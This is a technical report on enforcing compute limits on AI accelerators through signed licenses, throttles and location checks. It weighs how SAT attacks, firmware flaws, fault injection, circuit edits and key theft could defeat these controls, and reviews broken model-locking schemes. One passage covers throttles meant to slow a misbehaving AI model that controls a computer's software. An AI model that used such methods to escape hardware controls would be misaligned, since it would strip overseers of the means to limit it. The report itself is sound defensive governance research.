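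If each license uses up one fuse, it must cover at least 18 days for 100 fuses to last five years. Petrie's example license allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which a chip running at 2 billion cycles per second would use up in less than six days. The chip would need about 315 of these licenses to run constantly for five years, and more if the owner ever switched it off, because it then loses whatever remains of the current license. The regulator could issue larger licenses, but a chip could then run for longer after the regulator refused to renew its license.

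If a chip has no suitable memory, Petrie proposes that it generate a request containing random data each time it starts and wait for the regulator to sign the request. The random data is a nonce that replaces the counter.

Owners of chips already sold would have to install the update, and they have little reason to do so. Petrie suggests making the update compulsory, or requiring it for buying more chips or keeping the warranty. The chip could prove that it has the new firmware by signing a report on its own state, which is called attestation. Similar reports could show that an owner has used earlier licenses and is not saving them for when the regulator stops issuing new ones.

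Petrie roughly estimated three months of work for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version, with deployment possible within a year. A version built into new hardware would take two to four years, but its limit would not depend on one piece of firmware and the few circuits around it.

### Thousands of security blocks

Petrie's embedded design, published in September 2025, spreads the limit over thousands of small security blocks, each of which controls a simple function that the chip needs to work. One block might perform additions. Another might contain a switch that sends a data packet left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1.

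When the power comes on, the block's allowance is zero and the switch does not work. The block first generates a 128-bit nonce using random bits from a ring oscillator, a loop of gates whose output flips at slightly irregular intervals. A small processor elsewhere on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks and passes them to the owner, who sends them to the authorizer. If the authorizer approves, it signs a license for each nonce, and the licenses return by the same route.

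The block then checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer built into its wiring. If the signature is valid for the current nonce, the block adds a set amount to its allowance and the switch starts to work. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. When the allowance reaches zero, the switch stops until the block receives another license.

The chip thus stops by default, and the authorizer never has to send a shutdown signal. Petrie chose this design because such a signal could not reach an offline chip in an unknown location. The processor that carries the messages needs little protection, since the block rejects the license if anyone alters it or the nonce in transit.

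The nonce serves the purpose of both the chip's identity number and the counter, because a license for one nonce won't work on a block with a different one. Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches one with an existing license at about 10⁻²⁵, assuming 36 trillion earlier licenses. That total is meant to cover a million chips over five years, with two licenses per block per day. Petrie's calculation lists 1,000 blocks per chip, which would give only 3.65 trillion licenses, while 36 trillion corresponds to 10,000 blocks per chip. The chance of a match is negligible in both cases if the nonces are random.

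However, the authorizer can't tell from a random number which chip it came from. Suppose an owner has approval for 1,000 chips and also holds 1,000 smuggled ones. If the authorizer only limits how many nonces it signs, the owner could submit nonces from the smuggled chips instead. The owner couldn't run all 2,000 chips at full capacity, but an authorizer that cares which chips are running would need a separate way to identify them.

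At two licenses per block per day, a million chips with 10,000 blocks each would need 20 billion signatures a day, or about 230,000 per second. Renewing every block on a chip takes less than a megabyte of data, with 16 bytes per block for a nonce and 64 for a typical signature.

A program that never used the blocks' functions would escape the limit, so Petrie recommends auditing the chip's layout to confirm that every path for computation and data passes through several blocks. But each block slightly delays the signals it controls, and at 2 billion cycles per second a signal has only half a nanosecond to get from one flip-flop to the next, so the designer has to look for places where signals have time to spare.

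Legitimate owners' chips also stop if they lose contact with the authorizer for longer than their allowance lasts, so Petrie suggests licenses valid for days and emergency connections such as satellite links. But longer licenses also let chips run longer after the authorizer stops renewing their licenses. If the authorizer lost every copy of its private key, the chips would stop permanently, so Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places. To limit the damage if a key is stolen, the authorizer could use different keys for different batches of chips or require several parties to cooperate on each signature.

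Petrie suggests combining these blocks with the variants that store secrets, so that a single flaw doesn't defeat every block on a chip.

### Checking the area estimate

Most of a security block consists of the circuit that checks signatures. Petrie proposes the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), which has much shorter keys than RSA, and cites a compact circuit for it with fewer than 9,000 gates. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. Then

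10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors,

which is 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion. The arithmetic is right, but 0.5 percent is a share of the transistors, while Petrie presents it as a share of the chip's area. Memory cells pack more tightly than other logic, so the blocks would probably cover somewhat more of the silicon than this.

The figure of 40,000 transistors per block is also tight, since it leaves about 4,000 for everything except the signature check. Storing one bit in a flip-flop takes roughly 20 transistors, so a 128-bit nonce takes about 2,600. If the block's function runs on every clock cycle, half a day of use at 2 billion cycles per second is 86 trillion operations. Storing that count takes 47 bits, or about 940 more transistors. That leaves fewer than 500 for the random number generator, the countdown circuit and the function itself, unless the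 block can reuse memory from the signature circuit.

Ansari also considers the budget tight, because it does not seem to include protection against attackers who measure the chip's power consumption or disturb its operation. In smart cards and payment terminals, such protection takes up considerable space. But the design could still be possible even if the estimate were far too low. Blocks ten times as large would use 5 percent of the H100's transistors, and using only a thousand of them would bring the share back to 0.5 percent.

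### A separate processor or a slower memory

Petrie and several colleagues have proposed another arrangement, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. A separate "guarantee processor" shares a tamper-resistant enclosure with the AI chip and monitors all instructions and data going in or out. It could count the chip's operations, enforce a license that expires, and produce signed records of what the chip has done. It could also apply more complicated rules than a security block could, such as requiring a majority of governments to approve certain operations before the chip performs them.

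Ansari considers this arrangement easier to protect physically, because the designer can concentrate on one enclosure, but a successful attack on that processor would defeat the whole limit. Nobody has published a measurement of how much the AI chip would slow down if all its traffic passed through another processor.

The cheapest approach would adapt the performance counters already in GPUs. According to Ansari, the H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, power consumption and traffic between chips, and a designer could add logic that compares their readings with a licensed maximum. But engineers built these counters for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari therefore rates this the weakest option against a hostile owner and suggests it mainly for domestic rules that cloud companies are willing to follow.

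This work deals more with how to authorize a chip than with how to slow one down. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) studied throttles that act on a GPU's memory system. The researchers simulated an Nvidia A100, an older AI accelerator, running the calculations that language models use most. A language model first processes the user's whole prompt, in a phase called prefill, and then produces the answer piece by piece, in a phase called decode.

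Cutting the L2 cache, a fast memory that all the GPU's cores share, to an eighth of its size reduced prefill performance by up to 80 percent but hardly affected decode. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly reduced decode performance by 80 percent but had little effect on prefill. A designer who wanted to slow both phases would therefore combine throttles. Lowering clock speeds also worked, but it slowed other programs more indiscriminately.

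The four throttles that Ma and colleagues selected add fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops, and performance settled at its new level within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond. Reducing performance by 80 percent makes a task take five times as long. The delay could give people time to respond to a misbehaving AI system, but an owner with enough hardware could compensate by using five times as many chips.

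Ma and colleagues consider an AI model with broad control over a computer's software, a malicious person, or both together, rather than a hostile chip owner. They assume that the person may have physical access to the chip, but that neither the person nor the model can alter its circuits. The throttles would respond to a separate trigger, which could be a signed message from an authority, so they could also be used in a licensing scheme. In such a scheme, an owner able to modify the chip would fall outside the assumptions behind the researchers' claim that nobody can bypass the throttles.

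### What exists in December 2026

Ansari's review of April 2026 rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware by how close they are to use. These ratings are the most relevant to compute limits:

| Mechanism | Rating in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| On-site inspection of data centers | Currently deployable |
| Location checks in software | Near-term |
| On-chip metering | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches built into hardware | Requires R&D |
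| Hardware-enforced licensing | Requires R&D |
| Training runs that need cryptographic approval from several parties | Speculative |

"Requires R&D" means that a mechanism is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate from the CNAS report on governable chips that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and another four years would pass before enough chips had them. If development began now, these limits would come into wide use sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. If Petrie's estimate of a year is right, firmware could arrive much sooner, but it would offer less protection.

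Companies have made more progress on checking where chips are. In one method, a server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip returns a signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Network delays can make the chip seem farther away than it is, so several servers have to take many measurements. Ansari cites an estimate that a system with several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

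On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The tool is free, and Nvidia presents it as a measure against smuggling and diversion (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), it covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs and uses data from the servers and communication delays to assess whether chips are in authorized locations. Tracking a chip's location does not limit how much computation it can do.

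A location check can become part of a compute limit if the chip stops working whenever the check fails. Ansari describes such a proposal, called region locking. Like a license, it would need a throttle and protection against owners who tried to disable it.

### What the law would require

The Chip Security Act moved closer to passing on December 3, when Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. The two other bills restrict sales of chips and of the equipment for making them. Scott's was the last approval lawmakers needed to attach the bills, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, but this one was not yet law as of December 4.

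According to Faisal, the Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require either tracking of exported AI chips or inventory checks. Newsroom America lists three ways to comply under the draft: facility inspections, company statements, and location signals from the chips. None of these requires a meter, a license or a throttle.

The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, gives Commerce up to a year after enactment to require the basic mechanisms. It also orders a study of "enhanced" mechanisms, due within two years of enactment, and gives Commerce up to two years after the study to require any it considers appropriate. If the bill becomes law at the end of 2026 with these deadlines, companies might not have to add enhanced mechanisms until the end of 2030, and Commerce could decide not to require any. The provisions that Rehman quotes do not make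 clear whether an enhanced mechanism could disable a diverted chip.

The European Union's AI Act places extra obligations on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but the chips keep running after a model passes that threshold. Ansari notes that regulators rely on figures that developers report and have no independent technical means of checking them.

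## Whether the SAT attack carries over to compute limits

The SAT attack finds fixed bits that are missing from a netlist by comparing the netlist with a working chip. Whether it threatens a compute limit depends on what the chip's owner doesn't know, what they can learn about it from a working chip, and whether knowing it would let them remove the limit. These factors vary mainly because designs differ in where they keep the secret that authorizes use.

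A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no SAT attack on an AI accelerator with a compute limit. That result is weak evidence of security, because Ansari found no working prototypes of on-chip meters or off-switches that anyone could have attacked. The comparison must therefore rely on published designs. The closest tested cases are locks that tie an AI model to particular accelerators, and researchers have broken one such lock.

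### When the signing key is not on the chip

In Petrie's main design, the manufacturer builds the authorizer's public key into the wiring of each security block. Someone who imaged the chip perfectly would have the complete netlist, including that key. The circuit's function, written earlier as *F*(*x*, *K*), then has no *K*. The two copies of the netlist that the SAT attack compares are identical, so the solver immediately finds that no distinguishing input exists. The attack ends without making any queries and returns the netlist the attacker started with.

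A licensed chip would not give the attacker any useful information. Its outputs show how it adds numbers and routes packets, which the netlist already shows and the limit isn't meant to hide. The limit depends on a few stored values that the owner may read but must not be able to change. In the embedded design these are the public key, the current nonce and the remaining allowance. The firmware design adds the chip's identity number and its record of used licenses. The SAT attack can't change any of these values, because it only discovers unknown ones.

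An attacker could instead use the solver to find a license that the checking circuit accepts, without needing a working chip. The formula would contain the public key and the current nonce as known values and the license as unknown bits. It has a solution because a valid license exists. With the small RSA key from the previous section, forging a signature for the message 5 means finding a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. Trying numbers in turn soon gives 14, since 14³ = 2,744 = 83 × 33 + 5.

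With a real key the task has the same form, but completing it would mean breaking the signature scheme. For a typical 256-bit ECDSA key, the best known general method on ordinary computers takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A billion computers each performing a billion steps per second would need about ten trillion years. The difficulty has little to do with the number of gates. The ECDSA circuit that Petrie cites has fewer than 9,000 gates, less than half as many as the largest circuit in the 2015 camouflaging experiments. The ECDSA circuit reuses its gates over many clock ticks, which makes the formula much longer, but the main obstacle is a mathematical problem for which nobody has found a shortcut.

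Owners would also collect genuine licenses, about 20,000 a day for a chip with 10,000 blocks, each renewed twice a day. Cryptographers require signature schemes to resist forgery even by an attacker who has seen valid signatures on many messages the attacker chose. If the scheme used to sign licenses meets this standard, old licenses don't help anyone produce a license for a new nonce.

Imaging the chip can thus reveal the limit's design, but the SAT attack doesn't help with that, and it provides neither the signing key nor a way to run the chip without authorization. A breakthrough in cryptography could still defeat the limit, but an attacker who had one could forge licenses from the public key alone, without querying the chip.

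### Secrets that the chip does store

Some mechanisms must store a secret. In the location checks that O'Gara and colleagues describe, for example, the chip signs its replies with a private key. According to Ansari, Nvidia already fuses keys into the H100 during manufacture, as the basis for signed reports on the chip's state.

A location key meets most of the SAT attack's requirements. It is a fixed set of bits on the chip, it affects signatures that the owner can observe, and the chip may sign as many challenges as the attack needs. The key is safe from a solver only because the formula connecting it to the signatures is too hard to solve.

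Petrie's symmetric-key variant of the security block depends on a hard formula in the same way. It is meant as a fallback in case quantum computers break the common public-key methods before their replacements are trusted enough. The block and the authorizer share a 256-bit key, which the manufacturer stores in antifuses, tiny links that can't be reset once set. In the simplest version, the authorizer would encrypt the block's nonce with AES-256 and send back the result as the license. The block would perform the same encryption and compare the two results.

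Judged by the number of queries, this variant looks very weak. AES turns a 128-bit nonce into a 128-bit result, so each genuine license rules out all but about one in 2¹²⁸ of the possible keys. The number of surviving keys falls as follows:

| Genuine licenses seen | Wrong keys expected to survive |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2²⁵⁶ |
| 1 | 2¹²⁸ |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2⁻¹²⁸ |

Three licenses therefore almost certainly contain enough information to identify the key, and a legitimate owner would see that many within days. But nobody knows how to compute the key from them in a practical amount of time. With SARLock, by contrast, the formulas are simple but the attack needs an enormous number of queries.

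The formula is hard because AES mixes its key into the data repeatedly. AES-256 has 14 rounds, and after a few of them every output bit depends on every key bit. A solver that guesses some of the key bits can deduce almost nothing about the others, so it rarely detects a wrong guess until it has guessed nearly all of them. In an ordinary locked circuit, a key bit usually affects only part of the logic. Locked circuits also often have many keys that behave identically, as Tan and colleagues mention, so the SAT attack can rule out whole classes of keys at once. It can't do this with a sound cipher, because different keys give different results.

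*CryptoMiniSat Switches-Optimization for Solving Cryptographic Instances* (2021) indicates how far solvers were from breaking AES. The study recovered keys from a reduced version with three rounds, a 64-bit key and four-bit words instead of eight-bit ones. This mostly took hours with the solver's default settings. By the paper's standard, AES would be broken only if a solver recovered a 128-bit key from ten full-size rounds. Solvers have improved since 2021, but the reduced version lacks most of what makes the real cipher hard. Nobody has proved that AES is secure. Confidence in it rests on cryptographers' failure to break it after decades of trying.

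A designer can also use a cipher badly. The 2016 lock described earlier fed a fixed message into AES, so an attacker could solve for the constant output and ignore the cipher. A license check avoids this problem by encrypting a new nonce each time, so the result for one nonce is useless for the next. The choice of cipher matters too, since no known method recovers an AES key as quickly as Tambe and colleagues recovered the key of STREAMLOCK's stream cipher.

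### Giving every block its own secret

An attacker might read a stored secret by physical means rather than recover it with a solver, which is why Petrie advises giving each block a different secret.

Unique secrets also remove the SAT attack's main advantage against locked circuits, which is that an attacker can buy one working chip, recover the key and unlock any number of others. When each block has its own secret, the answers from one block contain no information about the key in another.

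The authorizer could easily store the secrets. A chip with 10,000 blocks and 256 bits per block needs 320 kilobytes of keys, so the keys for a million chips would take up 320 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. But a thief who copied that disk could issue licenses for all the chips, so the authorizer would have to guard it as carefully as a signing key.

Petrie reports an area of 20 square micrometres for an AES circuit at the 40-nanometre generation. This must be a misprint, because only a few dozen gates fit in that space and an AES circuit takes thousands. The AES blocks would probably be about the size of the ECDSA blocks, which are still small compared with an accelerator.

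Another variant uses no cryptography. The manufacturer programs 10,000 random bits into each block and gives the authorizer a copy. The block's nonce selects 50 of these positions, and a valid license must contain the bits stored there. The owner can learn up to 50 bits of the secret from each license, so Petrie suggests renewing these blocks monthly instead of daily and allows for about 100 licenses over five years. In the worst case, the owner would learn 5,000 bits, half of the secret. The owner would then know about 25 of the 50 bits in the next license and would have to guess the other 25, which have 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible combinations. If the block waits one second between attempts, trying all of them takes about a year.

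The estimate is cautious in assuming that no two licenses reveal the same bit. If the nonces select positions at random, 100 licenses would reveal only about 3,900 different bits. A typical license would then contain 30 unknown bits, and trying every combination would take 34 years. In either case, a successful guess would give the owner only one month's allowance for one block, and the owner would have to guess again for the next nonce.

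A SAT solver doesn't help with this guessing. The secret bits are independent, so knowing some of them doesn't help determine the rest, and each rejected guess rules out only one combination, as in SARLock. The weakness of this variant is that its 10,000 secret bits would be used up after a few hundred licenses, whereas a cipher with a 256-bit key can authorize a block for as long as the chip lasts.

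### Locks that tie a model to an accelerator

Some researchers have put locking keys inside AI accelerators to protect the models that run on them. *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models* (Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava, 2020) introduced a scheme called HPNN, short for hardware-protected neural network. A neural network is made of simple units called neurons, each of which adds up weighted inputs and passes on the result. HPNN assigns a key bit to some neurons, and the hardware flips the sign of a neuron's sum if its bit is 1. The developer trains the network with a particular key and can then publish the weights, because the network works properly only on a chip with the same key. In the paper's tests, unauthorized use reduced accuracy by 73 to 80 percent.

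This arrangement closely resembles a locked circuit. The published model takes the place of the netlist, and an accelerator with the right key serves as the oracle. Li, Zhao and colleagues published an attack on it in *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks* (June 2024). They didn't use the SAT attack, because they consider it computationally infeasible against a whole network. The networks they studied calculate with real numbers, which don't translate directly into true-or-false formulas. A chip stores numbers with a limited number of bits, so such a formula exists in principle, but it would have to represent a huge number of multipliers, which SAT solvers handle badly.

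Their attack instead relies on the neurons outputting zero whenever their sum is negative. Suppose a neuron calculates 2*x* − 6 from an input *x*. At *x* = 3 the sum is zero, so flipping its sign makes no difference. At *x* = 3.1 the sum is 0.2. The neuron outputs 0.2 if the key bit is 0, but if the key bit is 1, the sum becomes −0.2 and the neuron outputs zero. An attacker can therefore learn the key bit by checking whether the output changes between *x* = 3 and *x* = 3.1.

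In a deep network, the attacker can reach a neuron only through the network's inputs and outputs. The attack therefore looks for an input that puts the neuron exactly at zero, then for a small change to that input that affects no other neuron in the same layer. The input that puts a neuron at zero depends only on key bits in earlier layers, so the attacker can solve the network one layer at a time. If some neurons have no suitable change, the attack adjusts its guesses for their key bits until the network's outputs match the oracle's, and checks the whole layer before moving on. Like the 2012 attack on locked circuits, this method isolates individual key bits where it can.

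It recovered every key bit in all 12 tests. The table gives the results for the longest key on each network and, for comparison, the average accuracy under 16 random wrong keys.

| Network | Key bits | Accuracy with the right key | Accuracy with wrong keys | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small two-layer network | 128 | 98.1% | 7.5% | 444 | 0.35 seconds |
| LeNet | 128 | 99.0% | 16.4% | 1,464 | 10 seconds |
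| ResNet | 196 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 122,744 | 21 minutes |
| Vision transformer | 196 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 95,808 | 1.9 hours |

On the two larger networks, a random key reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point, so a pirate would hardly have needed the attack. The tests locked only a small share of the neurons in these networks, and the others apparently compensated for the errors. With longer keys, a wrong key would probably reduce accuracy more, but the experiment shows that 196 bits are too few for networks of this size.

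### LLA

In December 2025, the same group proposed LLA, a stronger lock designed for large language models, on which HPNN has little effect (Li, Zhao and colleagues, *LLA*, 2025). In their tests on four models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters, wrong HPNN keys usually caused only a slight loss of performance, while wrong LLA keys consistently made the models unusable.

A language model is a stack of similar blocks. Part of each block expands the data for every word or word fragment into a longer list of numbers, then compresses it again. A few of these numbers are much larger than the rest and matter far more. The paper cites a finding that suppressing six of these outliers in one model did more harm than removing hundreds of thousands of ordinary weights. LLA selects the neurons that contribute most to the outliers and divides them into groups of 16. The developer rearranges the model's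 weights so that the calculation is correct only if the accelerator shuffles the numbers in each group into a secret order.

A network of small switches at the output of the accelerator's arithmetic units shuffles the numbers. Each switch has one key bit and either passes its two inputs straight through or swaps them. A group of 16 numbers needs 56 switches, or 3.5 key bits per number. A lock with 7,168 key bits, enough for 2,048 neurons, adds less than 0.1 percent to the amount of computation.

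With shuffling alone, an attacker could identify the few most important neurons and try every order for those. LLA therefore blends the protected numbers together first, so that each has a similar effect on the result and the attacker can't solve for a few at a time.

The group tested LLA against an attack that adjusts a guess at the secret order step by step until the model's outputs match those of an authorized accelerator. At best, the attack restored 86 percent of the protected neurons to their correct positions when 256 were protected, and 38 percent when 8,192 were. When they replaced the shuffling with HPNN's sign flips but kept the other improvements, the attack recovered the entire key for one of the models under several settings.

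These results are promising but preliminary. The designers tested their own lock, and each attack was limited to two hours on one workstation. The paper argues that LLA resists attacks like the one from 2024 but reports no test of this. It also acknowledges that an attacker with enough computing power could train a replacement for the whole protected block by imitating its behavior, without needing the key. Finally, it assumes that attackers can't run unauthorized models on the accelerator. That assumption would not hold for a compute limit, because the chip's owner normally chooses which programs to run.

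LLA and HPNN also differ from a compute limit in their purpose, which is to prevent people without the right chip from using a particular model. When an LLA accelerator performs any other calculation, its switches leave the numbers in their original order, so the owner can train or run other models without restriction.

### Why a fixed, shared key would make a poor limit

A developer who publishes one version of an LLA or HPNN model needs the same key on every accelerator meant to run it, as in ordinary logic locking. Suppose a manufacturer used such a lock as a compute limit, selling accelerators whose multipliers work only with a certain 128-bit key and loading the key only into chips for approved buyers. This would come closer to the conditions of the classic attack than any of the licensing designs do. The attacker would be looking for a fixed set of bits, could observe their effects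 on an approved buyer's chip, and could use the recovered key to enable every chip smuggled without it.

The manufacturer also couldn't withdraw the key. After a leak, the only remedy would be to change the circuit in future chips.

A lock used in this way would have to make a chip nearly useless for almost any calculation under almost any wrong key. Point-function locks don't do this, because their wrong keys hardly ever cause errors. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators*, showed how well an accelerator can work with a wrong key. They imagined a dishonest foundry that activates surplus accelerators with a chosen wrong key, so that the chips misclassify one kind of image but otherwise appear normal. On the largest accelerator they tested, the chosen key reduced accuracy on the targeted kind by 74 percent, but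 on other images by only 1.7 percent on average. Someone who wanted a smuggled accelerator for ordinary work would probably accept a loss of 1.7 percent. Locks that corrupt far more outputs would disable the chip, but the SAT attack can break them with few queries.

A license check avoids this dilemma because the chip can be completely useless without a license and still reveal almost nothing about how to make one. In a locked multiplier, the key bits take part in every multiplication, so each correct product from a working chip provides information about them. In a security block, the license only determines whether the multiplication happens. The product doesn't depend on the license, and a refusal looks the same for every wrong license.

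### The designs compared

The table compares the designs against the main requirements of the SAT attack, assuming that the owner has an accurate netlist and that the designers implemented the cryptography correctly.

| Design | Unknown fixed bits on the chip | What a working chip reveals about them | Prospects for finding them | What the owner would gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logic lock | Locking key, the same on all chips | Their effect on every output | Often good | All locked chips of that model work |
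| HPNN | Key for a protected model | Their effect on the model's outputs | Complete recovery in published tests | The model works without an authorized chip |
| LLA | Key for a protected model | Their effect on the model's outputs | Partial recovery in published tests | The model works without an authorized chip |
| License with a public-key signature | None | Nothing | The signing key is elsewhere, and finding it means breaking the signature scheme | Licenses for every chip that accepts the key |
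| License with AES-256 | A different key in each block | Matching nonces and licenses | Requires breaking AES | Licenses for one block |
| License without cryptography | 10,000 different bits in each block | Up to 50 bits per license | Guessing, which gets easier with each license | Licenses for one block |
| Location check | A different private key in each chip | Signed replies | Requires breaking the signature scheme | Another chip can reply in its place |

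### Knowing a circuit and changing a chip

An attacker can use a recovered locking key because every locked chip has a place to load it. A complete description of the security blocks doesn't help the owner of a chip with a compute limit in the same way, because the chip still accepts only valid licenses and its gates stay as the manufacturer built them.

An attacker can easily remove the limit from a netlist on a computer by replacing the output of each license check with a constant that means "valid", much as attackers removed Anti-SAT by fixing the output of a single gate. Making the same change to a finished chip requires physically altering it. Petrie argues that an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. For 10,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each, that is more than 50 million alterations.

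Someone who can manufacture new chips does not have this problem and could leave the blocks out. The strength of the cryptography would then be irrelevant, as it was when Tambe and colleagues bypassed STREAMLOCK's output masks. Their bypass worked even in a test where they had deliberately given the circuit the wrong key.

Few organizations could copy an accelerator in this way, because they would need a nearly perfect netlist of billions of gates and a factory able to build the chip. Ansari cites a count of fewer than two dozen facilities that could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023, with production dominated by TSMC, Samsung and Intel. The most plausible candidate is therefore a government with access to its own advanced factory. Copying the chip would be much harder for such a government than removing the limit, and it wouldn't need the SAT attack, because the license checks would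 be visible in the netlist.

A foundry that overproduces gains less from a licensed design than from a locked one. If it follows the customer's layout, its surplus chips have the same security blocks and need licenses too. But it could alter the blocks or use a different public key, so Petrie recommends that auditors take apart a sample of the manufactured chips and compare images of them with the approved design.

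An owner who plans to tamper with a chip would reverse engineer it mainly to locate the license checks and any paths for data or computation that avoid them. The images and the netlist provide this information, and the SAT attack usually adds nothing to it.

If the designer had camouflaged the security blocks, the SAT attack could help with the map. It might identify the hidden gates if the attacker could control and read the signals around them. The attacker would then know how the blocks work but would still have no license and would still have to alter the chip. Camouflage would also interfere with the audits that Petrie recommends, because inspectors could no longer tell from images whether a foundry had built each gate as designed.

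## Tampering, firmware flaws and how much protection is enough

An owner who can't forge a license may still get around a chip's compute limit. The firmware may contain a mistake, the circuits may be vulnerable to tampering, or somebody may steal the key that signs licenses. Designers have proposed defenses against all of these, but none is perfect. How much these weaknesses matter depends largely on how many chips an attacker can unlock with the same effort.

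### Threats and proposed defenses

| Threat | What it could give an attacker | Main defenses proposed | Effort for each additional chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware flaw | Every chip with that firmware runs without a license | Signed firmware, rollback protection, outside testing | Almost none |
| Induced fault | A check passes when it should fail | Fault detectors, random timing, many separate checks | Work on each chip |
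| Circuit edit | One check stops working | Checks placed close to essential logic, many blocks, enclosures | A lot of work on each chip |
| Leaked secret | Whatever that secret authorizes | A different secret in each block, or none on the chip | Work on each chip, or none if chips share the secret |
| Stolen signing key | Valid licenses or firmware for every chip that accepts the key | Several signers, guarded key storage, separate keys for batches | Almost none |
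| Supply-chain compromise | Chips leave the factory with a weakened limit | Audits of the design and of sample chips | Almost none |

A firmware flaw affects every chip that runs the flawed version. Software companies normally fix a flaw with an update, but the owner of a limited chip has good reason to refuse it. Rollback protection can't make the owner install a newer version, so Petrie warns that owners could exploit a single flawed release indefinitely. CNAS proposes a hardened security module that would block the chip unless its firmware is up to date, though a flaw in the module would defeat this defense. Petrie also wants testing by people with no ties to chip makers, because chip makers may care more about keeping costs low and not disturbing customers than about security.

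An induced fault is a brief disturbance, for example in the power supply, that makes a circuit produce a wrong result. Petrie and Aarne (2025) write in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a fault can make an unprotected device accept firmware that the manufacturer never signed. The embedded design relies partly on its large number of blocks for protection. Faults are usually unreliable against even one circuit, and an attacker would have to disturb thousands of blocks that run their checks at different, random times. Petrie also suggests detectors that reset a block's allowance when they sense a disturbance.

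Laboratories can also alter the wiring of a finished chip. According to Petrie, the features on current accelerators are too small for most common editing tools. Designers could make edits riskier by placing each check beside the logic it controls, and could keep several copies of the allowance counter so that one edit isn't enough. O'Gara and colleagues report that equipment for imaging and editing chips is getting cheaper, so these obstacles may shrink over time.

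A chip that uses a secret can leak it through its power consumption or electromagnetic emissions. Ansari lists this as a danger to Petrie's small security blocks, but it seems not to apply to the main design, because a block that only checks signatures has no secret to leak. It does apply to the variants that store secrets, and to any chip that signs reports about its state or location. Induced faults threaten all the variants, and the circuits to detect them would have to fit within an already tight limit on transistors.

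Without touching a chip, someone who stole the regulator's signing key could issue valid licenses, and someone who stole the manufacturer's could make modified firmware look genuine. Petrie's two precautions, requiring several signers and using separate keys for batches of chips, would both reduce the danger. If any two of three keys are enough to sign a license and each has an independent 1 percent chance of being stolen, the chance that a thief gets at least two is about 0.03 percent. If a million chips are divided equally among 100 keys, one stolen key would work on only 10,000 of them. But the authorizer couldn't replace a stolen key on chips already made with the embedded design, because the matching public key is part of their wiring.

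Ansari considers supply-chain compromise the more serious threat from governments, because a weakness inserted during design or manufacture can reach a whole production run. If every chip had the weakness, auditors could find it by taking apart just one, provided they recognized it. If a foundry altered only 10,000 chips out of a million, auditors would need to take apart about 300 at random for a 95 percent chance of including an altered one. Recognizing the alteration among billions of transistors would be harder than obtaining an altered chip. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) conclude that no single countermeasure gives enough protection. They recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for chips where a successful attack would do the most harm.

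### Resistance, evidence and response

O'Gara and colleagues define several terms for protection against tampering:

- **Tamper-resistant:** an attack costs more than some attackers can afford, but not all.
- **Tamper-evident:** an attack may succeed, but an inspector can quickly and cheaply see that it happened.
- **Tamper-respondent:** the device reacts to an attack, for example by erasing its keys.

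They use "tamper-proof" only for protection that no relevant attacker has the ability or budget to defeat. A safe is tamper-resistant, the seal on a medicine bottle is tamper-evident, and a cash box that stains the banknotes when a thief forces it open is tamper-respondent.

Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is enough to verify what chips have already done, because nobody could then tamper with large numbers of them unnoticed. A guarantee about future use also needs a tamper response. An owner who decides to break an agreement may not care who finds out, so the chip has to become useless before the owner can get around the limit.

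*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a tamper response for the enclosure that an AI chip shares with its guarantee processor. If sensors detect an intrusion, the system erases the secrets on both chips, including the key that signs reports. This prevents an attacker from using the key to make false claims, but the AI chip might still be able to compute. The design therefore includes an option to disable the chip permanently by blowing many microscopic fuses.

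Sensors need power, so an enclosure might be unprotected while the chip is in a warehouse or on a truck. O'Gara and colleagues suggest backup batteries, or a key that depends on the enclosure itself. Manufacturing leaves small, random differences in every enclosure, and the chip measures these when it starts to calculate its key. If someone damages the enclosure while the power is off, the next measurement gives a different key, and the chip can't decrypt its stored secrets.

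### From smart cards to accelerators

Many of these protections come from smart cards and the security modules that banks use. Smart-card makers improved their protections over years of fighting pirates who cloned pay-television cards. The best modules in banking and government withstand every known type of physical attack, and fail only when people run insecure software on them or connect them to insecure devices.

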